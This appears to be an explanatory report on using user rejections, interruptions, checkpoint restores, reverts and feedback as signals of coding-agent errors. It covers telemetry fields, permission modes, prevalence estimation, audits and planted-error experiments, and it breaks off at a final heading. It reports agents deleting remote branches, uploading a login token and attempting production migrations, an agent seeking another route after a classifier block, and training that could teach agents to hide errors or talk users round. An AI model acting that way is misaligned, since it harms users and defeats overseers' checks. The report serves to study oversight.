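# User rejections, interruptions and reverts as indicators of coding agent errors

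## What users do when a coding agent goes wrong, and what gets recorded

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands in a developer's environment. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The developer types a request, the agent works on it, and the developer looks at the result and types the next request. A turn is one request and everything the agent does in response. A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent.

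When a coding agent makes a mistake, users may decline a command, stop the agent halfway, complain in chat, throw code away, undo a commit or write to the vendor. A user signal is any recorded reaction of this kind that may indicate an agent error. These signals are attractive as an early warning because tools already log many of them and because they come from the person who knows best what the agent was supposed to do. But users also decline, stop and delete for reasons unrelated to error, and they overlook errors that matter. No public study so far links the whole range of signals to an independent record of serious mistakes.

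### One session, signal by signal

The following session is invented, but existing tools make the kinds of records it describes. A developer asks Claude Code to speed up the invoice page of a web shop. She has set the tool to require her approval before it changes anything. Her reactions will end up in three places: the telemetry, a stream of short structured records that Claude Code can export to her employer's server; the transcript of the conversation; and the history of the code in Git, her version control system.

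The agent first proposes a plan that replaces a library other teams depend on. The user picks "No, keep planning", one of the answers described in Anthropic's *permission modes*, and types that the library has to stay. This is a rejection, meaning that the user declines a proposed command, edit or plan before it takes effect. The transcript keeps her reason as ordinary text. The telemetry has a record for changes in how much the agent may do without asking. Approving the plan would have made such a change, but rejecting it does not, so her rejection doesn't produce that record.

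Next the agent proposes running a database migration, a script that alters the structure of stored data, and the command contains the live shop's address. She sees a permission prompt, which lets the user approve or decline a proposed action before it runs, and answers "No". The telemetry records the name of the tool, the decision and where the decision came from. It records the command itself only if someone has switched on detailed logging, and it has no field for why she refused.

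An interruption is when the user stops the agent in the middle of a turn, for example because she sees it rewriting tests that she never mentioned. Anthropic's list of telemetry events has no separate entry for interruptions, so anyone who wants to count them has to read the transcripts. Readers can see from the transcripts what the agent was doing when it was stopped, but they often have to guess whether the agent was wrong or the user had just remembered something she forgot to say.

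She then writes that the invoice totals are off by a cent because the agent rounds every line. This is pushback, a user message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in what the agent has just done. Pushback often includes the user's reason, which makes it the most informative of the signals, but somebody has to read it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had opted into public logging. After testing candidate models against human labels, they used a language model to sort user messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and messages without pushback. (Their "rejections" are chat messages, not responses to permission prompts.) Claude Code's default telemetry would not have been enough for this, because it removes the text of user messages and keeps only their length.

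The agent's repair makes the page worse, so she restores an earlier checkpoint. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each of her messages, and a restore returns the files, the conversation or both to one of these saved points. Anthropic's guide to checkpoints recommends them for recovering from mistakes, but also for trying out different approaches, so a restore does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong. A restore undoes edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. If a stray shell command wipes out a user's files, she cannot get them back this way, so some of the worst accidents may not lead to a restore.

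A user may delete a helper module that the agent wrote unasked, working in her own editor before committing. The agent's telemetry doesn't record this deletion, but comparing what the agent wrote with what was committed reveals it. Baumann and colleagues could make this comparison because the developers they studied had installed a logging tool from Entire.io that links sessions to commits line by line. The tool separates code that the agent overwrote itself from code that the user overwrote or deleted. The summary measure, code retention, is the share of agent-written code still present at a later point, such as the commit or a fixed number of days afterwards. Retention also doesn't show why users kept or removed code. Users kept a larger share of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything they committed, which the researchers note may reflect better code or less scrutiny.

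Two days after the commit, a customer receives an invoice with the tax charged twice, and the developer reverts the commit, which means recording a later change in version control that undoes it. Git's standard revert message identifies the undone commit but gives no reason unless the developer adds one. With detailed logging on, Claude Code records the identifier of each commit it makes, so an analyst can trace the reverted commit to the session that produced it. Without that link, the analyst can't establish where the reverted code came from.

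Last, she files a report with the `/feedback` command. A report can contain everything the other records lack, but it exists only if the user takes the trouble to file it. Since July 2026, Claude can draft these reports for the user to review and send, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.212* (2026), so an increase in reports after that date may only mean that reporting got easier.

By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts and file snapshots after about 30 days. If the double tax had come to light in the sixth week, the developer's complaint about rounding would already have been gone from her machine.

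### What a logged approval decision contains

The declined migration produces the most structured record of the session. According to Anthropic's *monitoring usage*, the reference page for Claude Code's telemetry, each permission decision creates an event that holds the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and a source, which takes one of six values.

Claude Code records a refusal at the prompt as `user_reject` if the user chose "No" and as `user_abort` if the user dismissed the prompt without answering. It records consent as `user_temporary` if the user chose "Yes" for a single action or, in some file prompts, for the rest of the session. If the user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for the future, the value is `user_permanent`. The value `hook` means that a script attached to the tool made the decision. Claude Code records `config`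 for every decision it makes without prompting.

So the record partly separates a fresh choice from a stored rule. If the developer approves a test command with "don't ask again" and the agent then runs it 200 times in an interactive session, the log shows one human decision and 200 automatic ones. The automatic decisions are logged as `config`, which also covers company policy, the active permission setting and actions classed as inherently safe. The event does not indicate which of these applied, so an analyst cannot tell which automatic approvals came from a user's earlier choice.

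The same value can also mean different things in different interfaces. When a user's rule forbids a call, an interactive session logs `config`, while a session run through Anthropic's developer kit logs `user_reject`. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also logged certain technical failures of the permission request as `user_reject`, including an input stream that closed while the request was waiting, so some of the rejections in older logs were not made by a person.

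Anthropic's *Monitoring*, an earlier copy of the reference page, describes a separate entry that records how long the tool waited for the decision. An approval after half a second probably involved little reading. A long wait is harder to interpret, since the user may have been studying the command or doing something else.

OpenAI's Codex similarly records each decision as approved, denied or aborted, along with whether it came from configuration or from the user (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*).

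### Permission settings, from "ask every time" to "never ask"

Users can reject an action only if the tool asks them to approve it. A permission setting determines which actions need approval, from every action to none. Claude Code has six such settings, and the middle column of the table below follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Setting | What runs without asking | What the user can still decline |
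|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Reads only | Most edits, shell commands and network access |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits, common filesystem commands | Most other shell commands |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that a classifier approves where auto mode is available | Chiefly the plan itself |
| `auto` | Everything, subject to background safety checks | Actions that the user or employer has marked for asking, and prompts that return after repeated blocks |
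| `dontAsk` | Only tools approved in advance | Nothing; the tool refuses the rest on its own |
| `bypassPermissions` | Everything | A short list of exceptions |

In auto mode, an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews most actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually looks for another way. The user sees a notification and can find the action in a list of recent blocks. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user can also object without being prompted. If she writes "don't push" in the chat, the classifier treats this as a reason to block a later push. An objection that would have been a user rejection in Manual mode is then a chat message followed by a classifier block.

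The default permission settings changed during 2026. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By September, new sessions on several subscription plans started in auto mode, and by November it was the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. A developer who updated the tool but kept the same habits would have declined far fewer commands at the end of the year than at the start, even if the agent's quality had not changed. Reports should therefore give the permission setting alongside any count of rejections. Claude Code logs each change of setting, so a company that keeps its telemetry can separate the effect of the setting from changes in the agent.

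### Three things that people call errors

In the invented session, the developer objected to a replaced library, a rounding bug and a migration set to run on the live database. Only the migration could have done serious damage immediately.

The library was work she did not want. The code might have run well, but it went against a preference or constraint the agent did not know about. The rounding was faulty work that is easy to fix if someone sees it in time. The migration belongs with consequential errors, which are agent mistakes that cause harm beyond the effort of correcting them, such as lost data, a broken service or a security flaw in shipped code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal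 computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations against a production database.

The boundaries depend on circumstances. The rounding fault takes a minute to fix while it is still on the developer's machine, but it becomes consequential once the shop has sent 10,000 wrong invoices. A "No" to an unwanted library and a "No" to a destructive migration can produce identical entries apart from the tool's name, so a count of objections is a poor measure of danger.

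### Sensitivity, precision and base rate

Two numbers describe how well a signal tracks errors. Sensitivity is the share of errors that produce the signal, and precision is the share of signals that come from a real error. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common errors are, whether or not anyone reacts to them. Sensitivity may depend on it too.

The precision of refusals as an indicator of errors depends on which errors count. Users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, so 10,000 prompts would produce 700 refusals. The other numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 actions would do serious harm, a base rate of 0.2%, and users refuse 15 of them. Sensitivity is then 75%, but precision is about 2% (15 of 700). If errors of any kind count, including unwanted work, perhaps 420 of the refusals qualify and precision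 rises to 60%.

The real values are hard to measure because consequential errors are rare and somebody has to notice them. To test its classifier, Anthropic assembled 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. They came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The company says the set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The set is suitable for testing a classifier, but it can't be used to measure the sensitivity of users' refusals because it excludes actions that everyone approved and nobody noticed later.

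### Three senses of "leading"

People who call user signals a leading indicator may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

A signal can come before an action does harm. The refusal of the migration did, because the command never ran. An interruption may also come in time if the user is quick, but a revert normally comes too late to prevent harm that began when the code went live. When a refusal prevents harm, there is no damage to show that it was needed. The shop's database is intact, so an analyst has to judge what the command would have done.

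A signal can also come before an independent record of the error. Lead time is the interval between a signal and the harm, or the independent record of the error, that it is meant to predict. The record has to be one that would exist without the user's objection, such as a failed test, an outage log or a finding from a security scanner. The developer's own revert is a poor choice because it comes from the same person who complained. The signal and the record also have to concern the same fault. The developer complained about rounding in the totals two days before a customer's invoice exposed the tax fault, so matching the two events by date alone would wrongly count her complaint as a warning of the tax fault.

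The third claim concerns a whole product. For example, refusals might rise among thousands of users after a vendor releases a new model, and confirmed incidents might rise some weeks later. Most individual refusals may be wrong, as long as the refusal rate moves with the error rate. For the comparison to hold, the mix of users, what they ask for, and the actions the tool presents to them must all stay stable. Claude Code's change of default in 2026 breaks this condition, since the setting alone could explain a drop in refusals over that year.

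## Theory: what a rejection rate can say about an error rate

Estimating a coding agent's error rate from its rejection rate is like estimating how common a disease is from a test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. The statistical method used for the disease problem shows that the same rejection rate is consistent with very different error rates. It also shows which further measurements would narrow the range.

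### From an error to a recorded objection

An agent's error becomes a user signal only if the user has an occasion to react (such as a permission prompt), notices that something is wrong, and reacts in the way the analyst is counting. A user who approves a command and then repairs the result by hand, for example, leaves no rejection to count. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly distinguishes between the availability of a cue, its detection and the means to intervene.

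Six quantities describe the process:

- *e*, the error rate: the share of the agent's actions that are errors
- *o*, the share of errors that give the user an occasion to react
- *d*, the share of those errors that the user notices
- *a*, the share of noticed errors to which she reacts in the recorded way
- *f*, the rate of the same reaction when there is no error
- *s*, the signal rate: the share of all actions that draw the reaction

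Errors contribute *e·o·d·a* to the signal rate. Correct actions make up the remaining 1 − *e* and contribute (1 − *e*)·*f*. Therefore:

*s* = *e·o·d·a* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

precision = *e·o·d·a* / *s*

The product *o·d·a* is the signal's sensitivity. In the invoice session, the dangerous migration passed all three steps and ended as a rejection. The doubled tax failed at *d*, because the developer could have objected before committing but didn't notice the error. The formula ignores users who overlook an error and reject the action for an unrelated reason. Counting them would add at most about 0.2 percentage points to *s* in the examples below.

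*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same pair of equations for a diagnostic test, where precision is called "positive predictive value".

### One rejection rate, two error rates

In a hypothetical example, users reject 3% of the actions of each of two agents. Every action triggers a prompt, and users who notice an error always decline the action, so *o·a* = 1.

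| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 2% | 10% |
| Share of errors noticed (*d*) | 50% | 10% |
| Rejection rate for correct actions (*f*) | 2.04% | 2.22% |
| Overall rejection rate (*s*) | 3% | 3% |
| Precision | 33% | 33% |
| Errors approved per 10,000 actions | 100 | 900 |

Agent B makes five times as many errors as Agent A, and its users miss nine times as many. Reading every rejection would not reveal this, because a reviewer would find 100 real errors among 300 rejections for either agent. Agent B's 800 extra errors are all among the actions that users approved.

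An analyst who knows the sensitivity and *f* can solve the equation for the error rate:

*e* = (*s* − *f*) / (*o·d·a* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The estimator fails when *o·d·a* equals *f*, because users then reject errors and correct actions equally often, so the rejection rate doesn't change with the error rate.

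When errors are rare, false alarms are the biggest problem in estimating their rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey barely constrains the true figure. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's false positive rate, which an earlier validation study estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

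### Ten dangerous commands among 10,000 prompts

Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than errors in general. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts (an earlier Anthropic figure was 7%) and that paid testers in a controlled experiment declined 13.6% of dangerous commands. A rough calculation combining these percentages is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the 3% comes from people working on their own projects, while the testers had no database of their own to lose.

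Assume that 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and that users reject 300 prompts in all. At a catch rate of 13.6%, those 300 include about 1.4 of the dangerous prompts, a precision of roughly 0.45%. The other 8.6 dangerous prompts are among the 9,700 approvals.

A precision of 0.45% is still about 4.5 times the base rate of 0.1%. This ratio doesn't depend on the assumed ten, because precision divided by *e* equals *o·d·a* divided by *s*, which here is 13.6 / 3. A security team with time to read 300 commands would on average find 1.4 dangerous ones among rejections and 0.3 among randomly chosen prompts, so rejections are of some use for deciding where to look first. Approvals provide almost no reassurance, because the chance that an approved command is dangerous is 0.089%, against 0.1% before anyone looked at it.

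Estimating the error rate from the rejection rate is much less reliable. With the same 3% and 13.6%, but an unknown share of dangerous commands, the equation gives an error rate of about 0.1% if users reject 2.99% of harmless commands, 0.9% if they reject 2.9%, and 4.5% if they reject 2.5%. An analyst would have to know *f* to better than a tenth of a percentage point to tell one dangerous command in a thousand from nine in a thousand.

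### What permission settings and expertise change

Permission settings affect *o*. For rejections, *o* is close to zero in the setting that bypasses permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this setting. Bypassing prompts also lowers *f* when the analyst counts per action, because users can't decline harmless commands either.

Counting rejections per prompt avoids both effects, but the actions that still trigger prompts are not a random sample of all actions. If a setting allows file edits without a prompt, the remaining prompts are mostly for shell commands, which may go wrong more or less often than edits do, so *e* now refers to a different set of actions.

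Interruptions and reverts depend on different opportunities than rejections do. A user can interrupt an agent only while watching it, and can revert only committed code. A change of setting may therefore eliminate rejections without affecting the number of reverts.

Expertise affects *d*, *a* and *f*. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people programmed with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Beginners resolved 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the differences between the groups are uncertain. Experience with agent tools made no measurable difference, which suggests that programming skill and time spent using agents shouldn't be combined into one "experience" variable.

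Expertise could raise or lower *a*. A skilled developer may object more firmly, or she may fix the bug herself because that is quicker than explaining it. Her *f* may be lower because she knows which alarming commands are harmless, or higher because she has strong views on style and turns down working code. A higher rejection rate among experts could therefore come from better error detection, pickiness, or both. Experts may also give their agents harder work, which would raise *e*.

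Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out targets from noise, separates two of these possibilities. If a person is better at telling errors from correct actions, *d* can rise and *f* can fall at the same time. If she needs less suspicion before she objects, both rise.

For example, suppose a user's suspicion of commands follows a bell curve, and erroneous commands look more suspicious than correct ones by one standard deviation on average. If she rejects 3% of correct commands, she catches about 19% of the errors. After a scare, she becomes warier and rejects 10% of correct commands, which raises her catch rate to about 39%. If 1% of the agent's commands are errors both before and after the scare, her rejection rate rises from about 3% to about 10%, while the share of rejected commands that are errors falls from 6% to below 4%.

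The threshold may itself depend on the error rate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. This shift in threshold did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. If the result carries over to reading shell commands, *d* and *f* will both fall as an agent improves, and part of any drop in rejections will come from users no longer expecting errors. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Users of coding agents seldom get such prompt feedback, so their shift may be smaller.

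It is therefore risky to compare two versions of an agent by their rejection rates. Suppose the old version errs in 2% of actions and users notice half of the errors. The new version errs in 4%, but its errors are subtler and users notice only a tenth of them. With *f* at 2% and *o·a* = 1 for both versions, the rejection rate falls from 3.0% to 2.3% while the error rate doubles.

Correcting both versions with a single set of user error rates can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined this problem for language models that grade other models. Youden's J is the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, and it is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the grader's accuracy differs between the two models, a shared correction produces a bias proportional to 1/J. In a test with biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 on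 one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler found that a shared correction could lead to a confident choice of the wrong model. In the example with the ten dangerous commands, the users' J is about 0.11.

### When only the flagged cases get checked

The share of confirmed errors that drew an objection overestimates sensitivity if people mostly investigate cases where someone has already objected. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

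Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients who have a scan, 100 get an abnormal result. Seventy-five of them agree to a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan had detected 50 of 55 cases, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But if 5 in 40 patients with normal scans have the disease, about 50 of the 400 do. Correcting for these missed cases and for the abnormal scans without biopsies lowers the sensitivity to 57%. The same corrections lower the false alarm rate from 42% to 9%.

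The mistake is common even where researchers are trained to avoid it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Readers can make the same mistake with records of coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, counts only problems that developers visibly corrected. According to its limitations section, this misses some kinds of problem more than others, because developers often fix small implementation errors silently in their editors but usually complain about some other kinds. Even the ranking of error types could therefore be wrong.

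The selection can also come from software. To compare permission settings, Anthropic re-graded sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. This gives the share of flagged sessions with serious harm under each setting, but not the share of all sessions, because harmful sessions that the pipeline missed are not counted. If the pipeline detects harm better under one setting than another, that difference also affects the comparison.

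### When the signal becomes a training target

Vendors have reason to train agents on rejections, since they want users to reject less and each rejection is a free label on the agent's work. But training that rewards a low rejection rate rewards real improvement along with ways to lower *s* without making fewer errors. The agent can make errors that are harder to notice, which lowers *d*. It can describe its work so persuasively that users with doubts give in, which lowers *a*. It can also choose routes that don't trigger a prompt, which lowers *o*.

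If an agent errs in 10% of actions, users notice half of its errors, *o·a* = 1 and *f* is 2%, its rejection rate is 6.8%. Halving the errors lowers the rate to 4.4%, and so does keeping every error but cutting the share that users notice from 50% to 26%. A training process that uses only rejections gives both changes the same reward, even though unnoticed errors fall from 5% of actions to 2.5% in the first case and rise to 7.4% in the second.

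Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. The Qwen Team (2026) apply this to their own coding models in *The Verification Horizon*. They argue that any automatic check on an agent's work is a stand-in for what the user wants, and that training widens the gap between the two. They decided against training a separate model to predict users' reactions because a stronger agent would learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

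One study trained a model on user reactions, and its results support the use of user signals. The data covered 535,737 exchanges from senior engineers at the researchers' company. A model trained to move away from behaviour the engineers had objected to solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repository bugs, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Tests graded the solutions without user input, so the objections must have contained real information about errors. The benchmark cannot show whether the remaining errors had become harder for users to notice.

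The team also had a language model label separately whether the user objected and whether the objection was fair, so a correct answer that displeased the user was not automatically counted as an error. This helps with *f* but does little for *d*, because an error the user overlooked produces no objection to label.

The randomised tests covered later address whether agents in live products learn to win over users without improving. Either way, a vendor that trains on a signal can't keep using the values of *d*, *a* and *f* it measured before training, and it needs a measure of errors that isn't used in training.

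### Random audits of sessions with and without signals

Rejections don't show how many of the actions that nobody objected to were errors, so somebody has to examine a random sample of those actions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) formally states that an observer learns whether a decision was an error only if someone audits it. Auditing a sample of sessions with signals gives the precision, and adding a sample of sessions without signals also gives the error rate and the sensitivity.

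Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions, of which 1,000 contain at least one rejection, interruption or complaint. Let *e* be the share of sessions with an error that matters. Auditors draw 200 sessions at random from those 1,000 and 200 from the other 9,000.

| | With a signal | Without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 |
| Audited sessions with an error | 40 (20%) | 6 (3%) |
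| Estimated total with an error | 200 | 270 |

The estimated error rate is 470 in 10,000, or 4.7%. Precision is 20%, and sensitivity is 200 / 470, or 43%. Pooling the 400 audited sessions without weighting each group by its size would give a sensitivity of 87%, because 40 of the 46 errors in those sessions came with a signal.

The audit found only six errors in 200 quiet sessions, so the error rate in that group is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 6%, or between 100 and 580 quiet sessions with an error. If the 200 errors in the other group are taken as exact, the sensitivity could be anything from 26% to 67%. The quiet group accounts for about 94% of the variance in the estimated number of errors, so auditing more quiet sessions would improve the estimate most. With the same total number of audited sessions, auditing 300 quiet sessions and 100 with signals would cut the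 standard error of the estimated number of errors from 112 to 97.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes the same imbalance in a real audit of a database-query benchmark's reference answers. Reviewers examined all 73 answers that an earlier procedure had flagged as suspect and found 40 defective. They also randomly sampled 40 of the 130 answers that the procedure had examined but not flagged, of which 8 were defective, and 40 of the 305 it had not examined. The interval for the estimated overall share of defective answers was 12.2% to 22.8%, and three quarters of the variance came from the answers the procedure had not examined.

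Sensitivity is much harder to estimate for rare, serious errors. If one quiet session in 1,000 contains a consequential error, an audit of 200 will find none about 82% of the time. The estimated sensitivity is then 100%, which is meaningless. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study that reported 100% sensitivity after finding no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Auditors can improve their odds of finding such errors by sampling more heavily from sessions that touched production systems or credentials, as long as they record each session's chance of selection and give every other session some chance of being selected.

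The auditors also need to use the same method for both groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a diagnostic test looks better than it is when researchers check its positive results with a better reference test than its negative ones. A company would repeat this mistake if engineers investigated every complaint by hand but checked quiet sessions only by running the test suite. The method has to be thorough too, because a reviewer who skims the code will miss many of the faults that the user missed, and the audit will then underestimate *e* and overestimate the sensitivity.

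Because permission settings and users' skill change the terms, the company would need enough audits to report results separately for each setting and level of experience. Even then, the audits would give only the product *o·d·a*. The company can get *o* from logs of which actions triggered a prompt, but separating *d* from *a* requires an experiment in which researchers plant errors in known places.

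## Controlled experiments: whether users catch errors put in front of them

Researchers who plant an error know it is there even if no user objects, so they can count the misses. The 13.6% catch rate used in the calculations above comes from the largest such experiment with a coding agent, which Anthropic published in August 2026 in the post announcing auto mode as the new default.

### One dangerous command per session

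Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

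Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) declined. The sample is large enough to keep sampling error small (the 95% interval is about 12% to 16%), so most of the uncertainty about this rate comes from the study's design.

Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers declined only 6 that the classifier let through. Neither the testers nor the classifier stopped the remaining 110. For commands this plainly dangerous, users caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. Users may add more when an action is harmless in general but wrong for their project, but the experiment didn't test this.

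Every planted command came with a prompt, so *o* is 1 and the 13.6% estimates the product *d·a* without separating the two. A tester who recognised the danger but approved the command because the environment was disposable counts as a miss, just like one who never read the command. The post also gives no refusal rate for the ordinary prompts in the same sessions (*f*), so it isn't clear whether testers declined dangerous commands more often than harmless ones.

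### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. The post doesn't include the method for choosing when to swap in the command, or the number of testers who saw it late. If the catch rate never exceeded 17%, the overall average implies at most about 300 late cases, and therefore at most about 15 refusals.

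The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. If the late commands had been subtler, the classifier would probably have missed more of them too, so differences between the commands are an unlikely explanation.

Older research on security warnings makes a real decline in attention plausible. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain-imaging experiments in which people saw the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell at the second showing and kept falling, and it fell more for security warnings than for ordinary software messages. Attention recovered after a period without warnings, and changing how the warning looked counteracted the decline. Permission prompts look much alike apart from the command inside them, so users are likely to habituate to them.

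In 2019, Busse and colleagues repeated one habituation experiment with an added payment and a different statistical test, and apparently could not reproduce the original data, according to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026).

If vigilance does fall during a session, a late refusal may be weaker evidence that a command was dangerous. Suppose users refuse 3% of all commands throughout a session. If they catch 17% of the dangerous ones, a refused command is 5.7 times as likely to be dangerous as the average command, but if they catch 5%, it is only 1.7 times as likely. If tired users also refuse fewer harmless commands, however, the ratio could stay the same even as they miss more dangerous ones. A company could find out which happens by planting several dummy commands in each user's ordinary sessions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes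 planting errors like these to check whether users' judgement is deteriorating.

### Which way the design pushes the result

The test environment probably lowered the catch rate. The testers had nothing of their own to lose. They also knew the project less well than developers know their own, so it was harder for them to tell an odd command from a routine one. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that permission decisions depend partly on the environment the agent runs in. Approving a command that wipes a disposable sandbox can be sensible.

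Real stakes may not make people much more careful, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers, of whom 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of agent action, those 65 reported approving without close review more often than the others did. Self-reports are weak evidence of behaviour, and this group may simply have been more candid.

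The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have biased the result in either direction. People usually take more care when watched, but a tester who believes the vendor is grading the finished code or the time taken has a reason to click through the prompts.

Planting one dangerous command per session probably raised the catch rate relative to ordinary work. One in a session of 50 prompts is 2%, which is likely far more than most developers meet, and the visual search experiments suggest that people report rare targets less readily. The command was also "clearly dangerous" and presumably had little to do with what the agent had been doing, whereas a real mistake often follows from a plausible plan. With only one response per person, nobody can tell whether a few vigilant testers would have caught nearly every such command or whether each tester had a small chance of catching any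 given one.

Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because a low score for human reviewers supported the product's new default. The post reports that score alongside the 97% of permission prompts that users approve in real use. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu had told an audience weeks before publication that for the main categories of risk "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". She may already have seen the results. Anthropic chose which commands to test and what to publish, which could have lowered the testers' score or raised the classifier's. The post doesn't list the commands. But the vendor recorded the responses, and counting approvals requires little interpretation. Even if the testers had caught three times as many commands, the classifier would still have scored far higher.

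The comparison between people and the classifier therefore seems more reliable than the 13.6% figure. A catch rate of 5% or 30% among developers working on their own code would not be surprising.

### Higher catch rates when errors are common

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher catch rate in another simulation where participants had nothing at stake. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

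So an artificial setting alone can't explain the testers' low score. Yan's participants had several advantages. Supervision was their whole task rather than an interruption to coding, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the session was too short for much fatigue. Their biggest advantage was that 39% of the actions were bad, so they saw bad actions often.

The same 34 people also refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required, which gives the missing *f*. Their refusals had a precision of about 87%. With the same catch rate and *f*, the precision would have been 1% if one action in 1,000 had been bad.

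Participants did not become more vigilant when they saw fewer prompts, even though they had asked for those prompts. A group of 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Part of the difference could be selection, since the wariest people had chosen "never" and didn't see those prompts. But the rule-setting group also blocked less overreach in total, even counting what the "never" rules blocked. Some of its members joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

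Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in the agent's code instead of its commands. Each participant had six short Python tasks, two of which contained a silent defect, one that the supplied checks missed.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan, approving every action | Dissanayake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 | 34 | 36 |
| Planted errors | 1 command per session | 7 of 18 actions | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks |
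| Errors caught | 13.6% | 59.6% | 39.4% |
| Range across items | Not published | 12% to 79% | 8% to 75% |

The ranges in detection rates matter as much as the averages. Nearly all of Yan's participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which looks helpful, but most refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling. A single sensitivity figure for "errors" averages over whichever errors the experimenters chose to plant.

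Many developers who review code carefully are less careful with permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review.

### Where checking breaks down

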